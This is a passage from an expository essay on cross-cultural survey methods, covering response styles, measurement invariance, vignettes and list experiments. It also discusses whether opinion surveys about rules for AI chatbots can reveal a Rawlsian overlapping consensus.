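Among the seven countries in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, average agreement that AI requires regulation was highest in China and lowest in India. Chinese respondents may want regulation more than Indian respondents do, but the gap could also appear if both groups wanted it equally. The two groups may have used the rating scale differently, had different ideas of a normal amount of regulation, seen the question translated differently, or differed in what they felt safe saying. Any of these could also hide a real difference between countries.

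### Habits of answering

A response style is a person's habit of using a rating scale in a particular way, whatever the question. Some people tend to agree with any statement, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Others favour the ends of the scale or avoid them.

Suppose that in each of three countries, 70 per cent of people think chatbots must admit when they are unsure and 30 per cent think they need not, and that people hold these views equally firmly everywhere. Interviewers read out the statement "Chatbots must admit when they are unsure" and ask people to rate it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). People in Country A tend to choose the ends of the scale, while people in Countries B and C avoid them. In Country C, a third of those who disagree say they agree, out of politeness.

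| Country | Answers | Recorded as agreeing (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% choose 5, 30% choose 1 | 70 | 3.8 |
| B | 70% choose 4, 30% choose 2 | 70 | 3.4 |
| C | 80% choose 4, 20% choose 2 | 80 | 3.6 |

The averages for A and B differ by 0.4 although the two publics have the same view. Reporting percentages instead of averages solves that problem, but it doesn't correct for politeness in Country C, which has raised reported support by ten points. Response style can also make countries appear to agree when they don't. If 90 per cent of people in Country B supported the rule, their average would be 3.8, the same as Country A's.

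A simple check for acquiescence is to ask the opposite question as well. If people in Country C were equally polite about the statement that chatbots need not admit uncertainty, 53 per cent would agree with it, after 80 per cent had agreed with the reverse. Researchers can also estimate each person's habits from a long questionnaire. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) uses the average of a participant's 36 ratings as a measure of acquiescence, and the share of 1s and 5s as a measure of extreme answering. It then repeats the analysis with adjusted ratings:

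adjusted rating = (rating − the person's average rating) ÷ standard deviation of the person's ratings

The adjustment removes both habits, but it also removes any real difference in people's overall level of approval. If every question in a survey were about the benefits of AI, the adjusted scores would not show whether people in a country were optimistic about AI or agreed out of politeness.

### Comparison with one's own society

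People often judge themselves against those around them. In *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, Heine, Lehman and colleagues illustrate this reference-group effect with height. A man of 5 feet 9 inches feels slightly tall where the average man is 5 feet 8, while a man of 5 feet 11 feels slightly short where the average is 6 feet. If a survey asked both men whether they were tall, their answers would suggest that the shorter man is taller. Similarly, a German who worries less about privacy than most Germans might call it "fairly important" to her. She might still object to a chatbot that someone in another country is happy to use, even though that person calls privacy "very important".

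The psychologists tested the effect with 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada and 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan. On a standard questionnaire, the Canadians described themselves as more independent, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they valued ties to others. When asked to compare themselves with people in the other country, the Canadians rated themselves as clearly more independent and the Japanese rated themselves as clearly more attached to their group. Participants may have been repeating stereotypes about the two countries, so the researchers also compared people of European and Asian descent within Canada, who presumably compare themselves with similar sets of people. These groups differed more than Canadians and Japanese people living in their own countries did.

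A more recent preprint, *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?*, disputes the effect with data from the World Values Survey and another international survey. People in rich countries place themselves higher on a social scale than people in poor countries do, and the correlation with national wealth is strong. This difference would not appear if people compared themselves only with their compatriots. The finding rules out a reference-group effect large enough to cancel every difference, but a smaller one could still shrink differences. People also know more about how rich their country is than about how strict its attitudes to privacy are, so they may find it harder to apply a worldwide standard to questions about AI.

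### Translation and disapproved answers

Translators usually check a questionnaire by having someone else translate it back into the original language. Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025), in *GAAIS-J*, did this for a Japanese version of a scale of attitudes to AI, had experts review the result and tested it on 3,689 people. They still had to drop one question because it was only weakly related to the attitude it was meant to measure. Back-translation catches wrong words more easily than words that have the right dictionary meaning but different associations, such as "accessibility" in the workshops in Nigeria, Japan and Germany. In the Global Dialogues, an opinion that people share can also lose votes because the software translated it clumsily.

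Respondents may also understand a question but give an answer they do not believe. People living under an authoritarian government have reason to be careful when a stranger asks whether AI serves society's best interests, especially if the government is promoting AI. In UNDP's survey, some of the many Chinese respondents who expressed confidence in AI may have been careful in this way, although the result alone does not show how many.

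Embarrassment can have the same effect as fear, and how embarrassed people feel depends partly on how researchers ask. World Values Survey's *WV6 Results By Country* (2019) describes fieldwork in which interviewers questioned one person in each randomly selected household face to face. In the Global Dialogues, some participants said online that they would consider a romantic relationship with an AI. Fewer would probably say so to an interviewer in their home, particularly with relatives listening.

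### What measurement invariance requires

Measurement invariance is the condition that a set of questions measures the same thing in the same way in every group compared. The usual test treats each answer as the result of an attitude that nobody can observe directly:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + random error

The intercept is the answer that a person with an attitude of zero would give, on average. The loading is how much the answer rises when the attitude gets one unit stronger. Suppose two people in different countries both have an attitude of 5 towards government oversight of AI, and the loading is 0.6 in each country. If the intercept is 1 in the first country and 2 in the second, they will answer 4 and 5, although they want oversight equally. A response style or a more strongly worded translation could cause this difference in intercepts.

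*Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* describes the three levels that researchers usually test, each of which includes the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | Whether people have the same broad concept, but no scores |
| Metric | The loadings | How the attitude varies with other things, such as age or religion |
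| Scalar | The intercepts | National averages |

Metric invariance without scalar invariance is like measuring temperature in Celsius in one country and in kelvin in another. A rise of ten degrees means the same on both scales, so researchers could compare how much warmer July is than January in each country, but they could not tell from the raw readings which country is hotter. Similarly, they could compare the gap in trust in AI between young and old people in Kenya with the same gap in Japan, but they could not tell whether Kenyans trust AI more than the Japanese do.

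Comparisons of many countries often fail the scalar test. Researchers can then drop the questions or countries that fit worst, or accept partial invariance if at least half of the questions work the same way across countries. A newer method, alignment, estimates national averages while allowing intercepts and loadings to differ somewhat between countries.

Such a correction can change how countries rank. In *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, Yang and Ma (2026) reanalysed a survey of 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions that measured trust in scientists with 12 questions about four qualities. The answers passed the metric test but failed the scalar one. Alignment gave acceptable results for only two of the qualities, benevolence and openness. In the new ranking, 62 countries changed position, one of them by 15 places.

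Most of those changes came from leaving out half of the questions. Yang and Ma found that 62 countries also moved when they dropped the same six questions without any correction. Alignment itself then moved 36 countries, and at least three-quarters of all the countries moved by one place or not at all. The original and corrected rankings had a correlation of 0.971. A reader could rely on either to separate the top of the list from the bottom, but not to tell which of two countries adjacent in the ranking trusts scientists more. Yang and Ma could apply the correction only to the half of the questionnaire that worked better, so these results give little reassurance about the rest.

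### The dispute over the World Values Survey

The Inglehart-Welzel map plots national averages, and comparing these is usually thought to require scalar invariance. The political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods (2016) tested the survey's value indices, including self-expression values, and concluded that they were poorly comparable across countries. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, recalls a similar attempt in which the countries differed so much that the statistical models never reached a solution.

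Welzel and Inglehart replied to these tests in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*. They argue that an index should be judged by its links to things outside the questionnaire, not by how closely its questions are related to each other. The standard tests assume a reflective measure, in which one underlying attitude causes all the answers. But an index can be useful even if its parts are unrelated, in which case statisticians call it formative. A cost-of-living index, for example, includes both bread and rent without assuming that their prices rise together.

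Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, added the argument that answers can fail an invariance test for arithmetical reasons, even if everyone understands the questions identically. Suppose people rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable divorce and homosexuality are. In a country where nearly everyone answers 1 to both, the answers vary too little to be strongly related. In a country where answers range from 1 to 10, people who accept one will usually accept the other, so the relationship will be strong. An invariance test detects this difference in the strength of the relationship. The team also reports that its index of emancipative values had the expected links with other measures despite failing the tests, and concludes that non-invariance is "inconsequential" for this purpose.

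Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reject both arguments. They object that Welzel's team gives too little theoretical reason to treat values as formative and does not discuss how much harder it is to validate a formative index. They also point out that factor models designed for ordered answer categories can handle answers bunched at one end of a scale.

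Correlations with outside indicators are also imperfect evidence that an index is sound, as the title of Fischer, Karl and colleagues' (2023) *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* indicates. If people in poorer countries agreed more readily with any statement, an index made of agree-or-disagree statements would correlate with national income even if it measured only that readiness to agree. Welzel's team answered its critics in *Against the Mainstream* (2023) by restating its position with a mathematical proof, and the debate has since spread to psychology. *The mismeasure of culture* traces invariance testing to worries about fairness in high-stakes tests of individuals, and considers it rarely appropriate for comparing cultures. In reply, *The mismeasure of comparability* agrees that passing invariance tests should not be a precondition for comparison, but doubts that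 correlations with outside indicators can adequately replace them.

Welzel's arithmetic shows that people may have understood the questions alike even when a test fails, but it does not show that they did. A correlation across dozens of countries can stay high even if several of them are misplaced. Such errors matter most when the differences being compared are small. On Tao and colleagues' map, GPT-4o was almost equally close to Finland and Andorra, and very far from Jordan. The gap between Finland and Andorra is too small to say which is closer. For Jordan to be the closest of the three, the questions would have to work so differently there that the map would be of little use.

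Differences between surveys may be a more serious problem than any single failed test. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), which combines political surveys from 155 countries, found that two survey programmes could place the same country up to 1.04 standard deviations apart. When a single programme repeated its questions, successive rounds differed by only 0.02 to 0.13 on average. Although 1.04 is the worst case and the other figures are averages, the difference is a good reason not to compare one country's result from Pew with another's from Ipsos.

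### Vignettes, forced choices and lists

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of imaginary people, whom respondents rate on the same scale they use to rate themselves. King, Murray and colleagues used them in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004) to study how much say people feel they have in government. One vignette describes Moses, who lacks clean drinking water, cannot vote and "suffers in silence". Others describe people with more influence, up to Alison, whose candidate is about to win an election on the issue. Moses has the same amount of influence whoever rates him, so if people in one country rate him higher, they must be using the scale more generously.

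The researchers then replace each person's rating of themselves with their position among the vignettes. With only Moses and Alison, the new scale would be:

1 = below Moses, 2 = level with Moses, 3 = between Moses and Alison, 4 = level with Alison, 5 = above Alison

King and colleagues asked 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones how much say they had in government. They also asked them to rate the people described in short vignettes on the same scale. Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election, yet the Chinese respondents said they had more say. Comparing respondents' ratings of themselves with their ratings of the vignettes reversed the result, because 40 per cent of the Chinese respondents rated themselves below Moses, a character who can't vote and feels that the government ignores his problem.

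The correction works only if people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the characters, and understand each character's situation in the same way. The first condition can fail when people are afraid to complain about their own government, because they may overstate their own influence and still rate Moses honestly. In China this would have made the correction too small, so the reversal would still hold, but on other questions it could mislead. Vignettes also lengthen the survey. King and colleagues usually use five to seven for each subject, although they suggest saving money by giving them to only some respondents. A survey on AI and privacy could describe one chatbot that forwards a user's message to a doctor without asking and another that deletes everything after each conversation, then ask people to rate how well each protects privacy.

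Forced choices deal with acquiescence more simply, because nobody can agree with both options. In Stanford's forum on AI glasses, Indian participants could support all four answers about who should set the rules in public. Having to choose one would have shown whether they had a favourite. But a forced choice does not show how much people like the option they chose, and it can leave out the one they would have preferred, as the Moral Machine left out equal treatment. Fear can also still affect the answers. Chinese respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment may have chosen government over technology firms because it seemed the safer answer.

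Researchers can use a list experiment to measure sensitive views without asking anyone to admit to them directly. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and say how many apply to them, but not which ones. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I do not trust my government to control AI". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30 per cent of people hold the sensitive view.

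This protection makes the estimates much less precise. If people's counts typically vary by about one statement, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with three for a direct question. That might be enough to detect that half of a country's critics are hiding their views, but not to compare two countries whose true figures are 30 and 40 per cent. A respondent who counts all five statements also reveals that the sensitive one applies to them, so researchers need to choose the harmless ones carefully.

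### How the AI studies were designed

*The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) found that even in psychology, researchers rarely run invariance tests and report them poorly. The table compares the main studies of AI values. It also includes the World Values Survey's new question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed that question using provisional data from 40,960 people in 24 country samples.

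| Study | Sampling | Languages | Response format | Invariance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, value indices | National samples | Local | Mostly ratings | Several; often failed |
| World Values Survey, AI question | National samples | Local | One question | Not established across languages |
| Moral Machine | Self-selected visitors | 10 | Forced choice | None reported |
| PRISM | Paid volunteers | English | Sliders, own words | None reported |
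| Anthropic's interviews | Volunteers among Claude users | 70 | Own words | None reported |
| OpenAI's Model Spec survey | Recruits who read English | Own language for answers | Ranking of four replies | None reported |
| Global Dialogues | Online panel, regional quotas | 7 | Multiple choice, votes | None reported |
| Stanford's chatbot forum | Volunteers from online panels | 4 | Mostly ratings, 0–10 | None reported |
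| Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment | Online panels | Several | Forced choice, ratings | None reported |

Most of these researchers asked only one question about each subject, so they could not have run the standard test, which needs several questions about the same attitude. Some scales for attitudes to AI have several questions, but the review *Contemporary AI attitude scale research* found that they measure substantially different things, from a general like or dislike of AI to ethical views. Researchers have also tested some of these scales only within one country. For instance, *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested a Chinese version of one scale on 920 undergraduates for invariance between men and women and between academic disciplines, which doesn't show whether Chinese and German scores are comparable. There is better evidence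 for the personal values questions in the European Social Survey. Wightman and colleagues cite two studies that found metric invariance for them, although comparing national averages would also require scalar invariance.

Comparisons within a country are much safer than comparisons of levels between countries, because a person's habits in answering surveys affect both of the answers being compared. Someone who rates everything highly will rate safety and innovation proposals equally generously, so Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that Germans put safety first does not depend on how Germans use a scale. How respondents use the scale does affect the averages for China and India on whether AI requires regulation. Likewise, when Stanford's participants answer the same questions before and after a discussion, most of the effect of their habits cancels out when the change is calculated. The gap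 that remains between Americans and Indians could still partly reflect how readily each group agrees.

Flanders and Nungsari's main result also concerns how answers relate to each other, rather than their levels. They found that optimism about science and technology in general was the strongest predictor of a favourable view of AI, and among the leading predictors in all 24 samples. Translation errors can't easily explain this consistency, because they would have to push in the same direction in every language. Acquiescence could explain some of it, because some people in every country approve of whatever the interviewer mentions, including both science and AI.

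## Whether surveys can detect an overlapping consensus

Even if researchers could compare answers perfectly across countries, so that 80 per cent support for a rule meant the same thing in Brazil as in Japan, an overlapping consensus would depend on more than how many people support the rule. It also depends on why they support it, whether they are willing to cooperate fairly with others, and whether their support would survive a change in who holds power. Some of Rawls's defenders conclude that opinion polls are irrelevant. His critics reply that he made claims about what citizens believe, and that researchers can check those claims.

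### Why answers may not be enough

In each of two imaginary countries, 80 per cent of people say in a survey that chatbots must not deceive their users. In Country A, the supporters think deception is wrong whoever benefits from it. In Country B, they belong to a political movement whose rivals own all the chatbots, and they would abandon the rule if they took over the companies. The survey results are identical, but Country A may have an overlapping consensus, while Country B has only a modus vivendi, or truce. Rawls distinguishes the two by whether support survives a shift in power, and neither country has had such a shift.

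Researchers could ask people what they would do if their own side controlled the chatbots. But the supporters in Country B have a reason to hide their intentions, and many honest people don't know how power would change them.

People who agree on a rule may also disagree about whether someone has broken it. Rawls calls agreement on a conception of justice "worthless" unless people also agree on how to assess evidence and decide whether its principles are satisfied. PRISM's participants asked for truthfulness but disagreed about how to establish the truth. They might all count towards the 80 per cent, yet some would accuse a chatbot of deception for repeating what medical experts say about a vaccine.

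Rawls also warned that a conception is "political in the wrong way" if it is fitted to the views people happen to hold. *In Defense of Rawlsian Constructivism* (Allen 2007) explains that an average of existing doctrines has the same weakness as a truce, because the agreed principles can change whenever the balance between groups does. Suppose a developer asks people how freely a chatbot should criticise religion, from 0 (never) to 10 (without limits), and adopts the average answer. If 60 per cent are believers who say 2 and 40 per cent are non-believers who say 8, the average is 4.4. If the proportions reverse over a generation, the average rises to 5.6. The chatbot would then criticise religion more freely although neither group had changed its view or heard a new argument, and each group would have learned that it can move the rule by growing.

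Yalcin (2015), in *A defence of public reason*, argues that Rawls was never asking how actual citizens maintain their allegiance to their institutions. On this reading, an overlapping consensus shows only that citizens could give priority to the demands of justice consistently with their reasonable doctrines. A philosopher could establish that consistency by studying the doctrines, but even a perfect survey would not test for it.

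### Majorities for separate principles

Survey reports usually give a separate percentage for each principle, but Rawls meant agreement on a whole conception. Suppose that 80 per cent of people endorse each of five principles for chatbots: honesty, privacy, political neutrality, asking permission before acting, and refusing to help with violence. The share who endorse all five could be anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent.

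It would be zero if each fifth of the population rejected a different principle. One fifth would reject only honesty, another only privacy, and so on, so every principle would have 80 per cent support and nobody would accept the full set. It would be 80 per cent if the same people rejected everything. If people's answers to the five questions were independent of each other, the share would be

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

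so about a third of people would endorse the full set. The problem shrinks quickly as support rises. With 95 per cent support for each principle, at least 75 per cent of people must endorse all five.

Longer lists make the problem worse. The constitution that Huang and colleagues compiled from Americans' votes contained 95 distinct ideas. If 85 per cent of people had supported each idea and their answers had been independent, about one person in five million would have endorsed all 95. The real share must be far higher, because people who agree on one idea tend to agree on others, but the separate votes do not show how much higher.

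If each person answered every question, researchers can easily measure agreement on a whole list of principles by counting how many people endorsed all of them. This count may still understate agreement, since someone who dislikes the privacy principle might accept the full list as a fair compromise. The best approach is to ask people about the list as a whole as well as about each principle.

### Agreement that rests on opposed beliefs

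People can also agree on an option because two disagreements cancel out. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler give the example of two people who both want to fight a duel because each is at least 85 per cent sure of winning. They want opposite outcomes and hold contradictory beliefs about which one will happen, and they would not fight if their beliefs were similar.

Economists call this spurious unanimity. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, uses it to argue against the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, the society should too. He imagines a poor country with old traditions of handicraft and farming that could build a bridge to a richer, fast-modernising neighbour. One group of citizens wants the bridge because they expect it to bring in many foreign people, products and techniques, and so end a way of life they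 consider backward. Everyone else wants it because they expect it to add a little convenience while leaving intact a way of life they value. Mongin argues that this unanimity gives an international organisation no reason to pay for the bridge.

The same thing could happen with a rule that chatbots must discuss religion with any teenager who asks. Suppose secular parents expect the conversations to make teenagers doubt religion, while religious parents expect them to strengthen faith. If each group values the outcome it wants at +10 and the opposite outcome at −10, the value it expects from the rule is

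expected value = (chance of doubt × value of doubt) + (chance of faith × value of faith)

| Parents | Chance of doubt | Chance of faith | Value of doubt | Value of faith | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 0.8 | 0.2 | +10 | −10 | +6 |
| Religious | 0.2 | 0.8 | −10 | +10 | +6 |

A survey would find that all parents support the rule. If research showed that the chance of doubt was really 0.8, the rule's value to religious parents would fall from +6 to −6 and the agreement would end. Mongin assumes that people who agree in this way are reflective and can defend their preferences. He also shows that, in the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, such cases are easy to construct whenever two people assign different probabilities to events and rank at least two outcomes in opposite orders.

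However, agreement can be useful even when people's reasons differ. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended what he calls incompletely theorised agreements, in which people settle a particular case without agreeing on the theory behind it. For instance, people may agree to protect an endangered species because one believes that animals have rights, another that God created the species, and another that it may be useful to medicine. Judges often agree on a verdict in the same way. Such agreements let people with different philosophies live together, though they may not help settle the next case.

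Sunstein's agreements are typically about concrete decisions and Rawls's overlapping consensus is about general principles, but differing reasons are harmless in both because the parties expect the same effects and can each accept them. The people who protect the species agree on what protection will do, and each of them wants it. Rawls's believer and his follower of Kant both expect toleration to let people worship as they choose, and each can support it knowing that. The religious and secular parents in the chatbot example, however, both support the rule only because they disagree about its effects. A parent with religious values who accepted the secular parents' prediction would oppose the rule, as would a parent with secular values who accepted the religious parents' prediction.

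Taken literally, Mongin's definition would also rule out Rawls's consensus, because it covers any preference that people share for different reasons. But he argues that an observer cannot rely on such a preference because the reasons behind it conflict, and this argument does not apply when people favour the same rule on the basis of different doctrines and agree about its effects. A practical test is therefore whether people would still agree if they all accepted the same facts about what the rule does. Researchers can run this test by giving respondents those facts and asking again.

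Agreement can also mislead when each person knows only part of the facts. Mongin illustrates this with balls drawn from an urn, but the same could happen with a chatbot that is safe as long as at least one of its two safeguards works. Ann knows that the first has failed, and Bob knows that the second has. Each assumes that the other safeguard works, so both tell a survey that the company should release the chatbot. Someone who knew about both failures would oppose the release, and so would Ann and Bob if they told each other what they knew.

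A lack of objections is even weaker evidence of consensus. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe two politicians who are unsure which of two outcomes a reform will have, and think the chance of the first could be anything from 20 to 80 per cent. One politician gains 30 from the first outcome and loses 70 from the second, and the other's payoffs are reversed. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because each would expect to gain from the reform at some odds within that range. Yet whichever outcome occurs, one gains 30 and the other loses 70. A developer who reported that "nobody objected" to a change in its chatbot might be relying on this kind of hesitation.

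### Klosko's case for surveys

Rawls hoped to find principles that citizens with conflicting doctrines would accept, and whether they accept them is partly a question of fact. Klosko (1993), in *Rawls's "Political" Philosophy and American Democracy*, argues that this commits Rawls to highly questionable claims about existing societies. Rawls starts from ideas he takes to be latent in democratic culture, including the idea that citizens can form and revise their own conception of a good life. In *Rawls's Public Reason and American Society*, Klosko complains that Rawls never presents evidence that people share these ideas. According to Allen, Klosko points out elsewhere that many religious conservatives do not see the ability to revise one's values as central to what a person is, and that about 20 per cent of Americans hold views Rawls would class as fundamentalist.

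Klosko proposes reversing Rawls's order by looking for agreement before settling the principles. His "convergence method", set out in *An Empirical Approach to Political Liberalism*, starts with the beliefs of everyone willing to live cooperatively with others. Theorists identify where those beliefs overlap, then derive the morally strongest principles they can from the overlap. Klosko admits that surveys are superficial, but thinks the only alternatives are anecdotes and "armchair sociology".

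The surveys Klosko cites suggest that citizens of democracies support free speech much less than Rawls's principles require. In Canada in 1987, 61 per cent of people would have let "members of extreme political groups" hold public rallies, but only 32 per cent would have let the group they most disliked do so. In British and American surveys from the same period, the figures for disliked groups were 34 and 33 per cent. Support for political institutions was much higher. In a 1992 survey, 88 per cent of Americans approved of Congress, 94 per cent approved of the Supreme Court and 96 per cent approved of the presidency. Klosko concludes that people in these societies actually agree on democratic procedures and a weaker set of rights than Rawls wanted.

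The Canadian result also shows that a survey can separate people who hold a principle from people who like it only in the abstract. About half of the support for rallies disappeared when people had to extend the right to a group they disliked. This is not quite Rawls's test, which concerns what people would do if they became dominant.

Rawls's defenders reply that Klosko mistakes the purpose of the theory. Allen argues that Rawls wanted a society that is both just and stable, and that Klosko's method could produce one that is stable but unjust. On this account, polls about what Americans believe cannot refute Rawls's starting ideas, because he took them from the institutions and historic texts of constitutional democracy. Under his method, known as political constructivism, the right principles are those that people's representatives would choose if they did not know the religion, class or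 talents of those they represented, so an unpopular principle could still be right.

Klosko's own sources support the worry about injustice. In an American study published in 1955, 60 per cent of people would not have let someone speak against churches and religion in their community, and 68 per cent would not have let an admitted communist speak. Principles drawn from what those people agreed on would have left atheists and communists unprotected. Klosko accepts that his principles may seem morally thin and sets aside the step in which theorists would strengthen them.

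Klosko has a better answer to the charge of being political in the wrong way. As Allen recounts, he would let the representatives know which doctrines exist in society but not which one each of them represents. They could then look for principles that adherents of every doctrine might accept, without bargaining for their own side. A developer could similarly show a panel the survey results for several religious groups and ask its members to draft rules they would accept whichever group they belonged to.

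The constructivist reply also leaves part of Rawls's theory open to challenge from evidence. People with different doctrines may not support an idea just because it comes from a constitution, and Rawls presented their support as a hope. In a passage Allen quotes, Rawls concedes that his theory would be "in difficulty" if his principles could not gain the support of reasonable doctrines. Allen answers that reasonable citizens will normally put political values first when these conflict with their other values. But if anyone who does otherwise counts as unreasonable, no evidence could count against this claim.

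### Refuting a consensus and nominating one

The two sides can agree that low support in a survey can show that there is no overlapping consensus, even though high support does not prove that there is one. Suppose a company said that all the major religions already endorse its rule. If a survey found that most Muslims or most Catholics rejected the rule after learning what it meant, the company would have to withdraw the claim.

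Such a result would be evidence only against a consensus today. Klosko distinguishes an actual consensus, on what people accept now, from a potential one, on what they could come to accept through education or philosophical reflection. Rawls thought that religious toleration had taken generations to become more than a truce. A poll of sixteenth-century Europeans would have correctly shown that they had no consensus on toleration, but it would have been a poor guide to whether one was possible.

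Researchers can also use surveys to find candidates for an overlapping consensus. Participants in Meta's 2023 forum almost unanimously supported telling users that they are talking to a machine, which makes disclosure a good candidate. People who know each doctrine well, such as theologians and philosophers, would then ask whether it can support the rule for its own reasons. Anthropic's talks with religious and cross-cultural groups could serve this purpose if they addressed specific rules.

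Principles that win such broad support may be too vague to guide anyone. The philosopher Gerald Gaus argues in *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* that reasonable people disagree about most political matters, and that the exceptions are "few and highly abstract". The principle that a chatbot should disclose what it is fits this description, since the forum's participants disagreed about how often it should do so. A developer has to choose when the chatbot does this, but could still treat disclosure as the shared principle and leave the timing to an ordinary vote or a setting, much as citizens who agree on free elections can disagree about the voting age.

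### Agreement across the world

Rawls's theory is harder to apply to the whole world because his conception of justice, as he describes it, "starts from within a certain political tradition", that of constitutional democracy. A researcher in the United States can at least ask whether Americans accept ideas found in their constitution, but users in Saudi Arabia, Sweden and China have no shared constitution to ask about.

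When Rawls turned to international relations in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he proposed principles for relations between peoples rather than seeking one consensus among all the individuals in the world. He included some societies that are not liberal democracies, as long as they respect basic human rights and are not aggressive. A similar approach to AI would seek a short list of rules that many kinds of society could accept, and let each decide the rest. A familiar drawback is that when the parties are peoples, a government or a majority may speak for dissenters, such as a woman who disagrees with her neighbours that it is acceptable for her husband to hit her.

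Human rights documents could provide part of the missing public culture, since governments in every region have signed some. They are weaker evidence of shared ideas than a working constitution, because people learn what a constitution means by living under it and watching courts apply it. Agreement may also be easier to reach because the values AI should follow are a narrower subject than Rawls's. People in different countries can agree that a chatbot should not pretend to be a doctor without agreeing on how to organise an economy.

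Someone must also decide whose views count as reasonable. In *Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls rejects doctrines that cannot accept reciprocity, the requirement to offer terms that others could accept as free and equal citizens. He also expects reasonable people to recognise that careful, honest thinkers will reach different conclusions about religion and morality. Klosko considers this too strict. A person may be certain that everyone who disagrees with her about God is wrong, yet tolerate them because she thinks forced faith is worthless. Klosko would count her as reasonable because she is willing to live peacefully with others.

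The choice of whom to exclude as unreasonable can greatly change a survey's result. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 respondents support a rule, and that researchers exclude 200 people as unreasonable, only 20 of whom support it. Support rises from 70 to 85 per cent (680 of 800). In *An Empirical Approach to Political Liberalism*, Klosko warns that a tailored definition of reasonableness could justify "virtually any principles whatsoever". An AI company that wrote the definition after seeing the answers could therefore manufacture a consensus for almost any rule it preferred.

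Including every respondent does not solve the problem, because some may want a chatbot that helps them persecute others. Ancell (2019) argues in *The Fact of Unreasonable Pluralism* that widespread support for unreasonable views is inevitable in any liberal society, and that an overlapping consensus cannot keep such a society stable. If he is right, a worldwide consensus is unlikely to be stable either. Researchers can at least help limit manipulation by choosing their definition of "reasonable" before collecting answers, basing it on questions unrelated to the rule under study, and reporting support under a strict definition, a loose one and none at all.

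### What a suitable study would need

A study designed to look for an overlapping consensus would have to collect five kinds of evidence that an ordinary poll leaves out.

To detect an overlapping consensus, researchers would ask people why they support a rule and compare the answers of, say, Catholics, Muslims, Buddhists and people with no religion. They should not require everyone to derive the rule from a doctrine, because Rawls did not expect every citizen to do so. It would be enough for a Buddhist to say that the rule is fair and that nothing in Buddhism conflicts with it. Researchers would also need to ask what people expect the rule to do, so that they could recognise when people endorse the same rule but expect different things from it.

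Almost everyone will oppose deception when they give up nothing by doing so, so surveys should also make respondents choose between values, for example by asking whether a chatbot may lie to a man with a knife who asks where his wife is hiding. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) shows that choices between two options have limits. Some priorities concern a rule's overall pattern of decisions, such as not letting harm fall mostly on one group, and people cannot express these one case at a time. Forcing a choice can also hide the fact that someone is torn, for example between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers. In simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Researchers should therefore allow that answer and also ask people to judge whole rules.

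A survey could test whether agreement survives reflection by having respondents hear the best arguments against their view, learn the relevant facts, and answer again. This would help expose agreements like the one between Ann and Bob, who supported releasing the chatbot only because they had not told each other what they knew.

**Endorsement when one's own side holds power.** Researchers could randomly assign half of the respondents to imagine that people who share their religion or politics run the company, and the other half to imagine that their opponents do. If people answered honestly, support for the rule against deception would be about the same under both conditions in Country A, but in Country B it would fall sharply when respondents imagined their own side in charge. To rely less on imagination, researchers could compare members of one religion in countries where they are the majority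 and where they are a minority, or question the same people before and after an election changes who governs. Neither comparison would isolate the effect of holding power, because countries differ in many ways and elections change more than who governs.

To test whether agreement is stable, a survey would have to question the same people again after a year or more. Surveying different people each time can hide changes of mind. If 80 per cent support a rule in both years, as many as 40 per cent of people could have switched sides, with 20 per cent ceasing to support the rule and another 20 per cent starting to.

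The table shows how well the main cases meet these requirements. "Partly" means that the researchers collected some relevant evidence, such as reasons that nobody has sorted by doctrine, or answers to the same questions from new samples.

| Case | Reasons by doctrine | Trade-offs | Reflection | Own side in power | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | No | Partly | No | No | No |
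| World Values Survey | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| PRISM | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's interviews | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's Model Spec survey | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Global Dialogues | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Stanford's forums with Meta | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment | No | Yes | No | No | No |

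None of these studies asked people whether they would keep a rule if their own side were in charge. Lundgren and Tallberg came closest by varying whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, but they did not say whose government or firm. This gap is among the easiest to fill, since it takes only one extra question and a random split of the sample.

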